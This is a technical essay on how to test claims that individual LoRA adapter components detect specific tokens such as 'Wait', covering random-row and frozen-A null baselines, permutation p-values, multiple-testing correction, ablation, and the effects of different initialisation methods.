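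|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Longer training can raise these values, and a fully fitted B can make the profiles identical if k is no larger than r. Inputs far from the mean also tend to produce a large response in any adapter, which makes profiles of lengths agree even without training. Dividing each response by the length of x − μ removes most of that effect.

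The frozen-A control includes all these sources of agreement. If the profiles of ordinary adapters correlate at 0.9 across seeds and those of the controls at 0.2, training must have turned A towards something common to all the runs. If both correlate at 0.9, B and the inputs are enough to explain the agreement. Training A might still have changed the adapters' relative responses to different texts. To check this, one can average the profiles within each group and look for texts to which the ordinary adapters respond relatively more strongly than the controls.

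The measurement has to be made at the adapted matrix. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) instead subtracts the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's and treats the difference as BAx. With adapters in many attention layers, that difference also includes the frozen layers' responses to earlier changes, so the inputs that produce the largest difference need not be the ones to which any single adapter responds most strongly. Step 1 should also be repeated with inputs from the adapted models, because earlier adapters alter the activations that later layers receive.

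K's study also shows why even a whole-adapter measurement needs the right baseline. K trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences and compared each of its feature directions with the closest of 16,384 features from the base model. The average cosine was 0.071, which K calls weak but non-zero alignment because random directions would give about zero. That is true of a single random pair, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions has a median cosine of about 0.066. K's medians were almost the same, between 0.0655 and 0.0671.

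## Testing one published claim from start to finish

One of the examples that Ward and colleagues chose to show from their rank-1 reasoning adapter is a component labelled as firing on the token "Wait". It makes a good test case because they published the adapter's weights, the component has a single row a, and the label is specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. Their paper doesn't include the test below, so all the outcomes given for it are illustrative.

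### Choosing the score and the text

"Fires on 'Wait'" could mean several things, and a researcher who picks the meaning after seeing the results can make almost any row pass. One workable score is the hit rate, which is the share of "Wait" tokens above a threshold that 0.1% of the other tokens exceed. It doesn't depend on the length of a. Since the sign of a is arbitrary, each row's score is the higher of its hit rates for the two signs, for random rows as well as the trained one.

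A high hit rate still allows many false alarms. If one token in 1,000 is "Wait", a row with a hit rate of 0.9 can fire more often on other tokens than on "Wait".

The published label also covers the commas and full stops around "Wait". The simplest approach is to leave these out of both groups and study them separately. Since "Wait" usually opens a sentence, a row that fires at the start of any sentence could be mistaken for a "Wait" detector. A second hit rate should therefore compare "Wait" only with other sentence openers, such as "But", "So" and "Hmm".

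The label came from 64 contexts in the adapter's own training text. The test needs new reasoning traces, on problems outside that set.

### Scoring the trained row against untrained ones

We run the new text through the adapted model once and record x, the input to the component's matrix, at every token. The residual stream of Qwen-2.5-32B has 5,120 numbers per token, so recordings for a million tokens take up about 10 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. We then score the trained row a, its initial values a₀ and m random rows on these recordings. The random rows must come from the same initialization procedure as a₀. Scoring 9,000 of them on a million tokens takes about 46 trillion multiplications, which one GPU can do in minutes.

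If k of the m random rows score at least as high as a, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(1 + m).

The more obvious formula, k/m, can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why that is dangerous. If training had no effect, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so k/m is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). No correction for multiple tests can remove a zero. In the paper's genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes produce about 30 zeros even if no gene differs between the groups. With 1,000 random rows for each of 448 components, about 36% of untrained adapters would have at least one zero, if the scores are independent.

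Adding 1 to both counts includes the observed value among the draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes this and proves when such p-values are exact. For the p-value to be exact here, a must be interchangeable with the random rows if training had no effect on it. This holds on the base model's activations but only approximately on the adapted model's, because the adapters in earlier layers trained alongside this component and may have learned to push "Wait" inputs along a₀. Scoring a₀ on the base model's activations too would show whether they did.

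### Allowing for the search

Ward and colleagues had 448 components to choose their examples from. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates, which gives 0.05/448, or about 0.00011. With m random rows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the test needs at least 8,959 rows to reach that threshold. With exactly 8,959 rows, the result is significant only if none of them scores as high as a, while with 99,999 rows up to ten can.

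Ahnouch and Elaachak used 999 draws per module in their audit of public adapters, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.001. That was small enough for their audit because they tested at most 64 components at a time and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, at a level of 10%. With 448 components, a level of 5% and 999 draws, the same procedure would select either no components or at least nine, so it would miss a real detector if there were only one.

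The token also came from a search: if the component had fired on "Hmm", it would have been labeled a "Hmm" component. Testing on new text doesn't correct for this search, because a random row will often detect the same token best in both texts. Suppose a random row's responses to 1,000 common tokens are independent and follow a bell curve. Only 0.27% of random rows would then have a response to "Wait" more than three standard deviations from the mean, but 93% would have a response that strong to at least one of the 1,000 tokens.

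So we must run the same search for each random row. On the training text, we find which token from a fixed list the row detects best, then we compute the row's hit rate for that token on the new text. We do the same for a, and drop the claim if its best token is not "Wait". Ahnouch and Elaachak likewise require null draws to go through the whole analysis, including the selection of results. They add that a study must report how its null was built, because the null is part of the scientific claim.

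Someone who had chosen "Wait" before looking at any component could skip the token search and score the random rows on "Wait" alone, but would still need to correct for the 448 components.

### Repeating the training

A million tokens are enough to measure one trained row very precisely, but that row comes from a single training run. Showing that training on these data tends to produce a "Wait" detector requires multiple independent training runs.

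*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* compares PivotLoRA with ordinary LoRA on GSM8K using three seeds. Pooling the answers to 1,319 questions over the three seeds gives a p-value below one in a million. PivotLoRA also won in all three pairs of runs, but a two-sided sign test on three pairs can't give a p-value below 0.25. The pooled p-value is good evidence about those particular adapters but much weaker evidence about what a fourth seed would produce. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with its 30 classification settings, which aren't independent because they share a model and tasks. It reran seven of them with five seeds.

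To test the "Wait" claim, one could train an ordinary adapter and a frozen-A adapter from each of six new seeds. The two adapters in each pair would share their initial A matrices and data order, but the learning rate for the frozen one would be chosen separately. Ward and colleagues trained their adapter on a single machine with eight GPUs, which means many laboratories could carry out the 12 runs.

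Each adapter needs its own recorded activations. If the frozen-A adapter were scored on its partner's recordings, its rows would get the same scores as a₀. Its own recordings include any changes that the trained B matrices in earlier layers made to the inputs.

The "Wait" detector may also be in a different layer in a new run. The component to test in each adapter is therefore the one that detects "Wait" best on the training text, and its score is its hit rate on the new text. Ordinary and frozen-A adapters then get the same search through 448 components.

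If the ordinary adapter scores higher in all six pairs, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁶, or 0.031. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.0625. The researcher doesn't need a Bonferroni correction if they choose only this statistic before training begins.

### Removing the component

A detector might have no influence on what the model writes. Ward and colleagues set each component to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after. Components in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, as did those on the MLP's gate matrices. An overall effect doesn't show whether removing the "Wait" component changes predictions more near "Wait" than elsewhere.

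The position at which it is removed matters too. When the model processes the token "Wait", it has already written the word and is predicting what follows. A component that fires there could affect whether the model revises its answer, but not whether it wrote that "Wait". At the full stop before the word, the model is predicting "Wait" itself. The published label covers both positions, so the test needs two measurements:

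- Remove the component at the punctuation before "Wait" and measure the change in the probability of "Wait".
- Remove it at "Wait", let the model continue, and measure how often it revises its previous answer.

The inconclusive steering experiments don't help here, because they concern producing the word and not detecting it.

It is better to remove a·x by replacing it with its average over the text than by setting it to zero, because setting it to zero also removes the part of the output that is the same for every input. One can then compare the change at "Wait" with the change at other sentence openers and with the effect of removing other components in the same layer.

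An effect concentrated at "Wait" would show that the adapter uses the component there, but not that the down-projection a learned to detect the word, because removing the component also removes b. Finding no effect would be ambiguous, because the other 447 components may perform the same function.

### What each outcome would support

The comparison with random rows uses the original component, and the comparison with frozen-A adapters uses the new runs. The comparison with a₀ should cover both the component and the runs.

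| Above random rows? | Above its own a₀? | Above frozen-A adapters? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The label can be explained by the layer's inputs. There is no evidence of a learned detector. |
| No | Yes | No | Training strengthened the response to "Wait", but only to a level that untrained rows often reach. |
| Yes | No | No | The row had this response from the start, or earlier layers learned to send "Wait" along a₀. |
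| Yes | Yes | No | Training turned the row towards "Wait", but adapters with untrained rows contain detectors that are just as good. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Training made the row input-selective for "Wait". |

If a beats the random rows but not a₀, the first thing to check is whether the random rows were drawn from the same distribution as the adapter's initialisation. Only about 5% of untrained adapters should contain any component that passes the corrected test, so a mismatch may be a likelier explanation than a lucky seed.

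As an invented example, suppose a has a hit rate of 0.92, a₀ has 0.04, and the best of 8,959 random rows reaches 0.71 on the token that gives it its highest hit rate. The p-value is 1/8,960, which just passes. If the six new ordinary adapters score between 0.85 and 0.95 and the frozen-A adapters between 0.30 and 0.45, the last row of the table applies. If the frozen-A adapters also score about 0.9, the row above it applies, even though the original component is unchanged.

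Removing the row supports a separate conclusion in each case. If a row passes all three comparisons but removing it has no measurable effect, training produced a detector that the adapter doesn't need.

### When the seed is lost

Knowing the seed may not be enough to recover a₀, because the same seed can give different results in another PyTorch release or on another platform (PyTorch, *Reproducibility*, 2026).

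The trained entries still provide some evidence of movement. By default, every entry starts within ±1/√d_in, or ±0.0140 at a width of 5,120, so any entry outside that range must have moved, unless rounding put it there. If training displaced the row by 5% of its length, spread evenly over the entries, about 60 of the 5,120 would lie outside. Because bfloat16 values of this size are about 0.00006 apart, only entries outside the range by more than that should count as evidence.

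The overall shape of the distribution gives a weaker test. Hugging Face checks that a newly created A is uniform and not Gaussian with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On a trained row of 5,120 entries, such a test would detect an evenly spread displacement only once it reached about 16% of the row's length. Movement from a Gaussian start is even harder to detect, because the distribution has no edge and can remain Gaussian after training. Only the spread of the entries would grow, and the row would have to move by about 20% of its length before that growth became detectable.

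These tests depend on knowing how A was initialized. In the classification code for PivotLoRA, the ordinary LoRA baseline stores A with its dimensions swapped, so the initial entries range between ±1/√r. At rank 8 and a width of 768, about 90% of the untrained entries would lie outside ±1/√d_in and look as if training had moved them. In embedding layers, Hugging Face's tests confirm that A starts at zero and B starts with Gaussian values, so everything in A comes from training.

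Knowing that the row's entries changed doesn't tell us whether the row turned towards "Wait". Without the initial row a₀, the original component can be compared only with random rows and retrained adapters. The new runs should save A before the first step so that at least their trained rows can be compared with their initial ones.

### When A starts from weights, gradients or activations

Some initialisations give A structure before training. The configuration file that Hugging Face's library saves with an adapter normally records which initialisation was used. This field is good evidence but not proof, because the library's own tests reset it to the default before saving a PiSSA adapter's initial values.

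PiSSA and MiLoRA start from the pretrained weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, write its singular value decomposition as W₀ = UΣVᵀ and give PiSSA's starting values as

A₀ = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ and B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^½,

where the subscript r selects the r largest singular values and their vectors. MiLoRA uses the r smallest. Both methods subtract B₀A₀ from the frozen weight so that the model's output doesn't change at the start.

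At rank 1, PiSSA sets a₀ to a constant multiple of the leading right singular vector of W₀, so a₀ is the same for every seed apart from its sign. Random rows are then the wrong null, because a₀ may detect "Wait" before training. Agreement between seeds isn't evidence of learning either. The remaining comparisons are with a₀ itself and with adapters that start from the same a₀ but train on other data, such as traces without the passages that begin with "Wait".

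The nonzero B₀ also changes the removal step. Setting a PiSSA component to zero deletes both what training changed and the part of the pretrained weight that PiSSA moved into the adapter. To undo only the training, one has to reset the component to its initial value, b₀a₀. For the whole adapter, the learned change is BA − B₀A₀, which can have rank 2r. This is why a rank-8 PiSSA adapter becomes a rank-16 adapter when converted to ordinary LoRA in Hugging Face's tests.

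Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the updates of PiSSA and MiLoRA still closely matched the singular directions they started from. But they describe the measured update as (α/r)BA, without subtracting the initial B₀A₀. Before training, that quantity consists entirely of the starting directions, so part of the match would appear even if the adapters had learned nothing.

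LoRA-One and LoRA-GA initialise the adapter from singular vectors of the task's loss gradient. The right singular vectors are weighted sums of the layer's inputs, so a₀ may respond to "Wait" before the first training step if those tokens have large gradients. The null should repeat the gradient estimate on many fresh samples of the task data, without training afterwards. For LoRA-GA, Hugging Face suggests 64 to 128 batches per estimate. If the trained a scores no higher than these draws, the adapter may still have got its preference from the task data, but during initialisation. Estimates from a different dataset would show whether the preference is specific to the task.

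Activation PCA initializes A with the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* measures how much of the difference between class averages such a subspace captures before training. For BERT-base at rank 8, a random subspace captures about 1% on average. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the PCA subspace captured 84% when the same 64 examples were used to find the subspace and to measure the classes. Using half of the examples for each step lowered the figure to 39%, partly because each estimate had less data. The null for such an adapter has to recompute the PCA on fresh samples of text and score the resulting rows on text that the PCA did not use.

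The starting scale also affects how much of A₀ remains after training. In PivotLoRA's classification runs, the length of A stayed within about 5% of its initial value over the first three epochs. In its reasoning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a typical A grew to 5.7 times its initial length in three epochs. It had started at about 1/17 the length of a default A, so it was still only a third as long as an untrained default A. A change of the same size would have left a default A much closer to its starting direction.
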